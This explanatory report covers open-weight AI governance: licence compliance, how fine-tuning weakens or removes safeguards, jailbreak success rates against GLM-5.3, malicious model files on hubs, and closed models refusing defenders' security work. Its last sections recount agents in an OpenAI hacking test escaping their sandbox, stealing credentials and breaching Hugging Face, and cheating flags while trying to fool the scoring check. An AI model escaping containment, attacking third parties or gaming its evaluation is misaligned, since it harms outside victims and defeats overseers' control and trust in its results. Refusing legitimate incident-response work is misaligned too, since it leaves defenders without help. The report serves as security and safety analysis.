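Large organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both documents. Even when a model came with everything required, the applications using it kept its copyright notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases.

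Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing". They blame it partly on the design of Hugging Face, where uploaders choose a licence in the model card and can easily forget to add the text. Programmers on GitHub usually include a licence file with their code. However, the comparison is unfair to Hugging Face because of how the researchers chose their sample. They identified an application's licence by scanning its files, so most applications without licence documents were left out, while models needed only a licence label to be included.

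The legal risk is also lower than one might infer from the percentages. Jewitt and colleagues warn that when the licence text is missing, reuse may fall outside the licence and leave the user without permission. But a developer who labelled a model MIT would have trouble persuading a court that users could not rely on that label. A company has more reason to worry about the owner of an earlier model or dataset, who never agreed to the MIT label.

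### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding tools, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without naming the model it was based on. A developer called Fynn intercepted network traffic from Cursor's software and found an identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Within hours, Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed that Composer 2 began as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to VentureBeat. Fynn noted that Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

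A user in Cursor's forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* quoted the naming clause and asked why Cursor had not followed it. The clause covered products earning more than $20 million a month, or $240 million a year. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue was above $1 billion, so the clause would have applied unless Moonshot had given it different terms.

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to Robinson, only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. This figure shows how much work Cursor did, but the naming duty still applies because the clause also covers "any derivative works".

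Moonshot's position seemed to change. Several of its employees posted that Cursor had not approached them for a licence, then deleted the posts, according to deepakness's *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*. Moonshot then said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation, and that Cursor had used it through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Fireworks also ran the model during Cursor's reinforcement learning, according to the company's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*.

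Moonshot's statement makes a breach unlikely, though outsiders cannot check the agreement. The public licence for K2.5 had no exception for customers of a hosting partner, but an owner can offer someone separate terms. Four months later, Moonshot included such an exception in the K3 licence, which exempts use through "certified inference partners" from both the naming rule and the need for a separate agreement. A company in Cursor's position could now rely on the published licence if its host were certified.

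Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company should have mentioned Kimi at the launch. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and explains that Cursor chose it after testing how well candidate models knew code and how efficiently they ran. Researchers can learn from the report where the model came from, but naming it there would not satisfy the public licence, which requires the name to appear in the product's interface.

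Moonshot might never have learned about an unauthorised use of this kind. People discovered the connection because Cursor had left the name in its network traffic, and a more careful company could have hidden it. Permutation tests on the weights could not have helped, because Cursor kept Composer 2's weights private.

Politics may now influence Cursor more than the licence does. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. In November, two US House committees published a report in which Cursor, citing geopolitical risk, said it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*).

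### Use restrictions as a safety tool

The best argument for use restrictions is that an ordinary company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will often avoid a forbidden use even if nobody is likely to sue. Restrictions can also cover things that are legal but that the developer considers harmful, such as some kinds of surveillance. They are easy to write, and they give a developer or a hub a clear reason to act against a derivative that openly breaks them.

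Licence terms are much weaker against people who intend serious harm. Someone planning a fraud or a biological attack is already prepared to break criminal law and is unlikely to stop because of a licence. The developer cannot see what people do with the weights on their own computers. Anyone who wants to avoid the terms can also look for a re-upload or a derivative with an MIT label.

Choksi and colleagues cite the criticism that use restrictions can be "governance theater", protecting publishers from liability while doing little to prevent harm. They also observe that restrictions on Llama 3 led people to spend their discussions complaining about access. Broad wording can deter legitimate users. A ban on sexual content, for example, might worry a company building a sex-education service, while the people it was aimed at ignore it. A model with use restrictions also doesn't qualify as open-source.

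There is little public record of anyone enforcing these terms. The court cases that Jewitt and colleagues cite on licence conditions concern ordinary software, and Moonshot's dispute with Cursor was about credit and commercial permission. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta replied that its policy forbade such use, but it could not take back the weights. The lack of lawsuits does not prove that restrictions have no effect, because developers may have settled other cases privately and some users have surely obeyed the rules unnoticed.

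Smaller developers do not seem to rely much on use restrictions. The Apache and MIT licences of Beam, Trinity Large and GLM-5 ban no particular uses. Moonshot's K3 licence requires users to obey the law, but all of its more specific conditions concern attribution and revenue.

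## What third-party fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards

Most companies that release chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as for help breaking into a bank's computers. This trained behaviour and any filters the company adds are the model's safeguards. Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary job can weaken its safeguards by accident. Some people use fine-tuning to remove them on purpose and publish the result, usually with a label that says so.

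### Losing safeguards by accident

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to show that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Meta had recently released its Llama models, and OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found that training a model on harmless, widely used datasets could damage its safeguards, though less than training on harmful examples did. They concluded that a developer's safety training, however good, may not survive customisation.

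Harmless data can weaken a model's refusals because they seem to depend on a small part of the weights. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for finding and repairing such damage, explains that training for a new task tends to overwrite that part. If a shop fine-tunes a model on thousands of customers' questions, each with a helpful answer, the training rewards the model for answering and never for declining. The shop's data would not show that refusals were getting weaker, and the model could look better on every measure the shop cares about.

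*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four earlier studies for the finding that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can scan customers' data for toxic text, but the scan would not catch these examples because they contain none.

According to *SafeTune*, researchers have repeated the result on several families of open-weight models, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters. An adapter can therefore weaken safeguards even though it leaves the base weights unchanged. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning made models less safe even when the tasks were harmless. The models were trained to judge whether film reviews are positive, solve school maths problems and sort news stories by topic. The four models tested, from Meta, Mistral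 and Google, date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 9 billion parameters, so it is less certain how badly the same training would affect a model like Beam or Large 4.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined derivatives that other people had published on Hugging Face, whereas the researchers in the earlier studies did their own fine-tuning. It started from a list of small language models released after September 2024, ranked by how many derivatives each had. The final sample contained nine models from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B family and five from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B family. Each family had an official instruction-following version for comparison. The sample is closer to what people download than models fine-tuned for a laboratory experiment are. But the researchers used model cards to choose a varied group and included some models whose makers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, so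 an average over these 14 models would not show how often fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident across the hub.

The usual way to detect a loss of safeguards is to send the same harmful requests to a model before and after fine-tuning and compare how many it answers. *SafeTune* warns that relying on one set of requests is unreliable. A fine-tuned model might, for instance, still refuse questions about weapons but help with fraud when the original model would have refused.

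Few people run even one such test on derivatives. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a policy paper, points out that a developer's safety evaluation covers only the exact model tested. If that model passes, its fine-tunes might still fail, and nobody has to check them before use. The paper argues that the difference between what developers evaluated and what people use grows with each generation. This is plausible, since documentation also shrinks from parent to child, but the paper reasons from how derivatives accumulate and does not measure the effect over several generations.

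Companies that want to keep a model's safeguards can limit how far fine-tuning moves the weights, as *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* proposes, or add a patch afterwards, as *Safety Direction Adapter* does without further training. They could use Reflection's measuring tools for Beam to check whether such measures are needed. Repairs often assume that safety and ability occupy separate parts of the weights, but *SafeTune* cites a study that could not cleanly separate the two. A patch may therefore remove some of the skill that fine-tuning added, so companies should repeat both their safety tests and their ordinary tests after a repair.

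### Removing safeguards on purpose

People often remove a model's safeguards deliberately. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, doing so can cost as little as a few hundred dollars in computing. Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and were able to tamper with all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The choice of developer therefore makes little difference to someone determined to have a model without refusals.

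Most people don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because others have already published models without them. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), published by the news site Transformer in November, reported that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. That is about 0.2% of the models on the hub. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted the models under just one of these tags and found over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

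The tenfold increase is good evidence of growth, since both counts use the same tag. Other counts are harder to compare. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, by the MIT researcher Stephen Casper (2025), puts the number of such models at around 7,000 in November 2025. That is higher than the figure for July 2026, probably because Casper searched for different terms. All these counts miss modified models that aren't tagged as such, and they may count a model more than once if people have uploaded quantised copies of it.

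Models with their safeguards removed mostly comply with harmful requests. Researchers at Anthropic removed the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), the original refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the modified version refused between 2% and 12%. Its score on science questions did not fall. One Hugging Face user who published a modified GLM-5.3 claims a refusal rate of 7.5%, according to Stokel-Walker. The uploader has a reason to advertise a low number, but 7.5% is within Anthropic's range. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 repositories and tested selected modified models on requests that included election disinformation and instructions for crimes, which are closer to everyday misuse than hacking.

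Hugging Face has removed at least one model of this kind, which its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

For years, the main harms from a model without safeguards were offensive text and bad advice. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 2026) that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could now build working cyberattacks largely by itself. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders five months earlier because it had the same ability.

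In one test, a model had to write a complete exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for known bugs in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second test, on 100 tasks involving open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Both differences are so small that they could be due to chance. GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June, scored zero on the second test.

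The researchers also tried the models on more realistic work. One researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

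The researchers then tried three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's refusals, 50 times each, in a simulated setting. The least effective worked 64% of the time, another worked 92% of the time, and altering the weights worked every time. Fasano and colleagues write that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But according to Vonk, only one of the three could be tried on Claude, because Anthropic's customers can't access the weights or control the model closely enough for the other two. Claude refused that one. So the difference is due partly to better safety training and partly to Claude being closed, and an open-weight developer can copy only the training.

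Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to alter the weights, and it estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Building Arcee's Trinity Large, a cheap model for its size, cost more than 4,000 times what Anthropic spent.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and says it held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety testing and strengthen the model against misuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also planned to give selected security partners access in controlled environments. But the company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise. Once the weights were public, the controlled programme could no longer limit who used those skills, and other people published modified versions within days.

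Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers and governments distrust open ones. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has no such interest, and it also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then. But it put the best American models about four months ahead. Vonk gives CAISI's scores on the Chrome test as 61.1% for GLM-5.3 and 100% for the best American model. These scores are much higher than Anthropic's because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. The two assessments are compatible, since GLM-5.3 could match a model from April and still be well behind the best ones available in September.

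### Why ability and missing safeguards matter together

The number of working exploits an attacker gets depends on how often the model refuses and how often it succeeds. Suppose an attacker makes 100 requests for an exploit, and the model succeeds in 12% of the tasks it attempts, as GLM-5.3 did on the Chrome test. If the model refuses 90 requests, the attacker can expect about one working exploit from the other 10. If it refuses only 7, the attacker can expect about 11. This estimate is crude, because a real attacker would rephrase refused requests and might succeed more often on easier targets.

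The same calculation gives zero for a model that cannot do the task. GLM-5.2 failed everything in Anthropic's second test, so removing all its refusals would not have helped an attacker there. The number of modified models on a hub is therefore a poor measure of danger. A thousand modified copies of an old, small model may matter less than one copy of GLM-5.3. The same method of removing safeguards also becomes more dangerous each time a developer releases a more capable model.

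Hardware still limits who can use such a model. Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 comes in 141 files and needs data-centre machines. But an attacker can rent these machines by the hour, and smaller models that run on a single machine are improving.

### Making models that resist modification

A developer who expects others to tamper with a model can try to make tampering slow and expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes three main approaches: restricting access to an ability (for instance, by filtering requests), removing the ability after pretraining, or preventing the model from developing it during pretraining.

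Users of an open-weight model can leave out any filters. Unlearning, which means removing knowledge after pretraining, has not worked much better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) write in *DETER* that fine-tuning can quickly undo it. Casper said in November 2025 that the techniques of the time withstood "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of hostile fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples, and ordinary fine-tuning often takes more steps than that.

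The most promising approach so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, argue that this can make an open-weight model more resistant to tampering. Someone who removes refusals exposes knowledge that the model already has. If the training data left out a subject, the attacker has to teach it to the model, which requires suitable texts, some expertise and more computing. Casper estimates that careful selection of training data improves resistance by a factor of about ten. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that Rathi and Radford, among others, found that undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

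Glarou and Jaggi tried to improve on filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and proceeded in two parts:

1. They filtered medical text out of the data used for pretraining.
2. During pretraining, they alternated ordinary training steps with steps that pushed the model to predict medical text worse.

They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the model on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. They measured how many tokens it needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At one billion parameters, the model with both filtering and suppression needed more than 20 times as many tokens as a model with filtering alone.

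Stronger suppression makes the model worse at predicting the text its developer wanted it to learn. Glarou and Jaggi found that this trade-off became more favourable as models got larger. That is encouraging, but the trend may not continue to models as large as Z.ai's GLM-5, which has over 700 times as many parameters as their billion-parameter model. A 20-fold increase in cost would also matter less to a government than to a hobbyist. If the original fine-tuning cost $50, a well-funded attacker could easily pay $1,000.

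Filtering has done worse in some biology models, which learn from genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may still be able to recover harmful abilities through fine-tuning. Even without fine-tuning, the researchers could use Evo 2's internal signals to predict some properties of viruses about as well as with a model trained on unfiltered data. Evo 2 probably learned much of the missing information from related sequences still in its data.

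The same problem could limit filtering against cyberattacks. Finding a security flaw draws on the same understanding of code that makes a model a good programmer, which is what most customers of these companies pay for. By contrast, a developer can leave out most texts on a rare pathogen without making the model worse at writing emails. Filtering also doesn't prevent harms that need no special knowledge, such as writing convincing scam messages. And a user can paste a missing document into the conversation, so a filtered model might still help interpret material it never saw in training.

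Only a developer that does its own pretraining can use this defence. Reflection, Mistral and Arcee could adopt it for their next models. A company that builds on someone else's base model, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-3, has to accept whatever the original developer left in.

### Whether a modified model adds to the risk

Defenders of open models often argue that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, or how much it adds to existing dangers, as Meta did with its Code World Model. Applied to models without safeguards, the argument goes like this:

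1. People who want to do harm can already get similar help elsewhere. They can use other models, or remove the safeguards from an open model themselves.
2. Publishing another modified model therefore adds only the difference between the help it offers and the help they already had.
3. This difference is small.
4. Restricting such models would impose real costs on people who use them for good reasons.
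5. Hubs and governments should therefore leave them available.

The more capable a model is, the fewer alternatives attackers have. Thousands of modified models can write an abusive message, so one more changes little. But when GLM-5.3 was released, only vetted users could get American models with comparable hacking skills. The first modified copy of GLM-5.3 gave many people something they could not easily get before, and the tenth added much less. A hub that judges each upload separately will nearly always conclude that it is too late to make a difference, even though it was not too late when the first copy was uploaded.

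The argument also assumes that attackers can remove safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can, but told Stokel-Walker that there is a gap between doing so and distributing the results on a mass scale. Someone who downloads a finished model needs neither the skill to alter the weights nor the money to pay for it. This matters most for people with modest abilities, who far outnumber expert hackers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security practitioner who thinks attackers' skill with AI lags behind their desire to use it. If so, lack of skill currently holds many of them back, and ready-made models remove part of that obstacle.

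Some evidence suggests that the added harm has been small. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to the model. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. The lack of attributed attacks is a fair challenge to the more alarming predictions, but weak evidence that attackers aren't using the model. They can run it on their own machines, where no provider keeps a record, and investigators often can't tell which tool wrote an exploit. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt new software and for victims to discover attacks.

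The harm from open image generators is already clear. Casper says that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because the models work offline and nobody can moderate them.

If open models reach a given level of hacking skill a few months after closed ones, a release mostly brings forward something that would have happened anyway. Those months can still be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But the head start is getting shorter. The UK's AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones in cyber capability by 6 to 10 months, while GLM-5.2 trailed by 4 to 7 months.

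Restrictions can also hinder legitimate security work. Security teams have to write working exploits to find out whether a flaw is dangerous, and a cautious model may refuse to help them. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 during an attack on its own systems after a commercial model had refused to help. In The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng calls the episode a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. The episode is a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for publishing copies without safeguards, unless the standard version would also have refused.

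Researchers also need these models to test for dangerous abilities and to learn how refusals work and how to make them last. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether such models should be available. The developer of one program for removing safeguards was more relaxed, saying it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". That seems a fair description of what most users want, including novelists and people with embarrassing medical questions, but the answers from a model as capable as GLM-5.3 can include a working attack.

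A hub could make people apply for access to the most capable modified models and still serve most professional users. At least one uploader of a modified GLM-5.3 already makes users accept conditions before downloading it. An attacker could simply accept the conditions, so somebody would have to check who the applicants are and why they want the model. These checks would be a lot of work for someone who uploads models as a hobby.

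## How hubs check uploads for malicious code and false identity

A malicious model file can do harm before the model writes anything. In some formats, opening the file runs code that an attacker has put there, and that code can copy the user's passwords. Hugging Face scans uploads for such code, but researchers have found attacks that its scanners missed. Attackers also imitate trusted developers to get people to download their files. In July 2026, AI agents used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face.

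### File formats that run code

Many developers save weights in Python's pickle format, the default in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the stored data, which Python carries out when someone opens the file. These instructions can load and run functions installed on the user's computer.

Programmers like pickle because it can save almost any object, but an attacker can add commands to a pickle file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives a harmless example, a file that prints a taunt and then loads its data as usual. A real attacker would leave out the taunt, so the model would seem to the user to work normally.

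Safetensors removes this danger by storing only numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run. The security company Trail of Bits audited the format in a joint project with the AI developers EleutherAI and Stability AI, according to Hugging Face.

Pickle is still used mainly because so much already depends on it. While safetensors was still experimental, Hugging Face predicted that it would take time to find a format everyone liked and persuade people to switch. Someone has to convert each old model, and developers rarely update a model after releasing it. Pickle can also store things that safetensors was not designed for, such as the settings of an unfinished training run.

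Safetensors protects only the weight file, but a repository can also contain scripts, and some models need their own Python code to work. A user who runs a malicious script is at risk even if the weights are safe.

### The checks on an upload

According to *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face scans every file with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone changes a repository. ClamAV catches many dangerous files but doesn't cover attacks that use pickle files.

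Hugging Face lists the functions that each pickle file would load. Its scanner reads the file's instructions without running them, and the site shows the list beside the file and highlights anything suspicious. Loading a model can require a function that rebuilds a grid of numbers, but hardly ever one that runs system commands. Hugging Face warns that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe functions only "in a best-effort manner", and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

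Two security companies also scan model files for Hugging Face. JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms, since code inside weights "is not always malicious", according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checks files in pickle, Keras and other formats for attacks. It also benefits from reports by outside researchers who look for flaws in return for rewards, according to the *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI.

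Hugging Face also offers secrets scanning, which looks for passwords and access tokens that people have left in their files by mistake. Anyone who finds a working token can act as its owner and may be able to replace the owner's models with malicious ones.

Files receive a badge once ClamAV has scanned them. If ClamAV finds an unsafe file, the site shows a warning on the repository. A new file may have no badge for a few minutes, or for longer if the scan fails. People who download a model through code, without visiting its page, may never see the warning.

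### What the scanners miss

The security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's pickle scanner had missed, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. The scanner and Python read pickle files differently, so a file the scanner could not process could still run code. Hugging Face quickly removed both models after ReversingLabs reported them in January 2025.

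The scanners still had gaps eight months later. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes how Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious file to a test repository, where no scanner flagged it. An attacker could have used the file to swap the model a user wanted for a different one. Trail of Bits makes a competing scanner, so it had a reason to publicise the failure, but its test is simple and hard to dispute.

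These findings show that malicious files can get through, but not how often they do. Hugging Face's pages on malware and pickle scanning don't give error rates or the number of files flagged.

Hugging Face has proposed a stricter approach of flagging every function that isn't on an approved list. This would catch attacks that use functions not yet known to be dangerous, but it would also flag harmless models that use unusual code.

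### Why most alerts can be false

Even a scanner that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms if malicious models are rare. Suppose that 300 of the 3 million models on a hub are malicious, and that a scanner catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. At these rates, which are invented for the example, the scanner would flag 285 malicious models and about 30,000 harmless ones.

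| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 285 | 29,997 | 30,282 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 2,969,703 | 2,969,718 |
| Total | 300 | 2,999,700 | 3,000,000 |

Only 285 of the 30,282 alerts (0.9%) are real. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take one reviewer about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. The hub cannot sensibly delete every flagged model either, because it would remove about 105 harmless models for each malicious one.

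Raising the detection rate to 99% would hardly improve these odds, as still only 1% of alerts would be real. If the scanner instead wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless models, there would be about 300 false alarms, and almost half of all alerts would be real. JFrog therefore has good reason to focus on reducing false alarms.

The hub could also require two scanners to agree before it acts. If both had the original error rates and made their mistakes independently, they would jointly flag about 271 malicious models and 300 harmless ones. The hub would miss about 29 malicious models, compared with 15 with one scanner. But the scanners' mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because the same unusual but harmless code could easily trigger both.

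Users should still take a warning seriously, because in the example a flagged model is about 94 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. Someone who can easily use another model should do so, even though the warning is probably wrong.

### Impostors and reused names

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. An attacker can choose names that resemble those of a trusted developer and copy the developer's model card.

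In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the model card was almost identical to OpenAI's, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script. On Windows computers, the script downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

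The fake repository reached first place on the site's list of trending models in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore nearly useless for estimating how many people ran the script. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

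Safetensors would not have prevented this attack, since the malicious code was in a script. A scan of the uploaded files also could not have found the password-stealing program itself, because the script downloaded it from another site.

HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six repositories that another account had uploaded two weeks earlier. The repositories' names suggested that they held quantised, merged or uncensored versions of models such as Qwen and Gemma. People often download such versions from volunteers they have never heard of, so an unfamiliar account name would not have seemed suspicious.

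Attackers can also impersonate a company. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an unverified organisation account under a company's name. Employees found the account, assumed it was official and joined it. Someone who controls such an account could see the models employees upload there and perhaps replace them with altered versions.

Abandoned account names are a related problem. If a developer deletes an account and the hub lets someone else register the name, the new owner can upload a different model at the old address. Programs written to fetch the original would then download the replacement, and the people running them might not notice.

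### Checking where a model came from

A hub can reduce impersonation by confirming that an account belongs to the organisation it names. This would have helped the employees who joined the fake account, provided they knew to look for the confirmation. It helps less when people download derivatives from hobbyists and volunteers, because those uploaders have no company for the hub to check.

Users can protect themselves against later changes to a model by requesting a fixed revision. Hugging Face gives each version of a repository an identifier calculated from its contents and history. If a program requests an exact version and somebody has since replaced the repository, the request fails instead of returning the new files. However, users who fix a revision also miss later corrections, and they aren't protected if that revision was already malicious.

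Cryptographic signing helps users check who made an upload. The uploader signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who steals only the account password cannot produce a valid signature. Hugging Face supports signing with GPG, a common encryption program, but points out that a signature shows where a file came from, not whether it is safe. A user also needs a reliable way to learn which key belongs to the developer.

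A bill of materials is a list of the parts that make up a piece of software. For a model, it might list the exact weight files, the base model, the datasets and the versions of any programs needed to run it. When researchers discover a malicious component, a company with such lists can quickly find which of its products contain it. But the list depends on its author to enter accurate and complete information, and tests that compare weights can check only the lineage it gives for the model.

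These measures seem most useful for companies, which can make their engineers follow them. A hobbyist trying out a new model is unlikely to check a signature. In its guide to pickle, Hugging Face recommends relying on signed uploads, but the guide includes no figures on how many uploaders sign their files.

### How OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and turned off its usual filters to measure their full ability. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the later break-in to a research model that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model then on sale, also took part with reduced safeguards.

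OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. From 8 July, agents got around this by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. Artifactory's maker, JFrog, also makes a scanner that checks models on Hugging Face.

On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the site. It confirmed that the accounts could upload files, and it shared the credentials with other agents. Hugging Face's secrets scanning is meant to find exposed credentials, but these were still in the dataset and worked.

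The next day, an agent published a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers open datasets automatically so that visitors can preview the contents. When the servers opened this one, they returned private files from Hugging Face's system, including credentials. Agents then used a second flaw in the same software to run commands, eventually on 41 of the programs that process datasets.

The victim of this attack was the hub, whereas a malicious pickle file harms the person who downloads it. Hugging Face has to open files from strangers to offer previews, so it faces some of the same dangers as its users.

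The stolen credentials gave the agents access to more systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one program to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging.

### Detection and OpenAI's admission

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The system connected several weak signals of a break-in, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered was on 13 July.

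Staff then had to work out what the agents had done. The closed models they tried first rejected their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company reconstructed the attack in hours and says this would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company's systems.

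Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. This is sensible for a large company but hard for a small one, because GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE. Hugging Face also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed providers could help by giving known security teams special access, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face afterwards.

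Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* described it as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its research systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after discovering they had been stolen, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same attack. In its public admission on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

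OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent it. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the program offline and fixed the flaw it had found, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded more quickly to some of the early signals.

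### Why the agents did it

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had over a thousand records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

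Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw OpenAI had told them to exploit could not be exploited. They started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained a flag and fail them if they had not hacked the target as intended. Most of their later work went into fooling this check.

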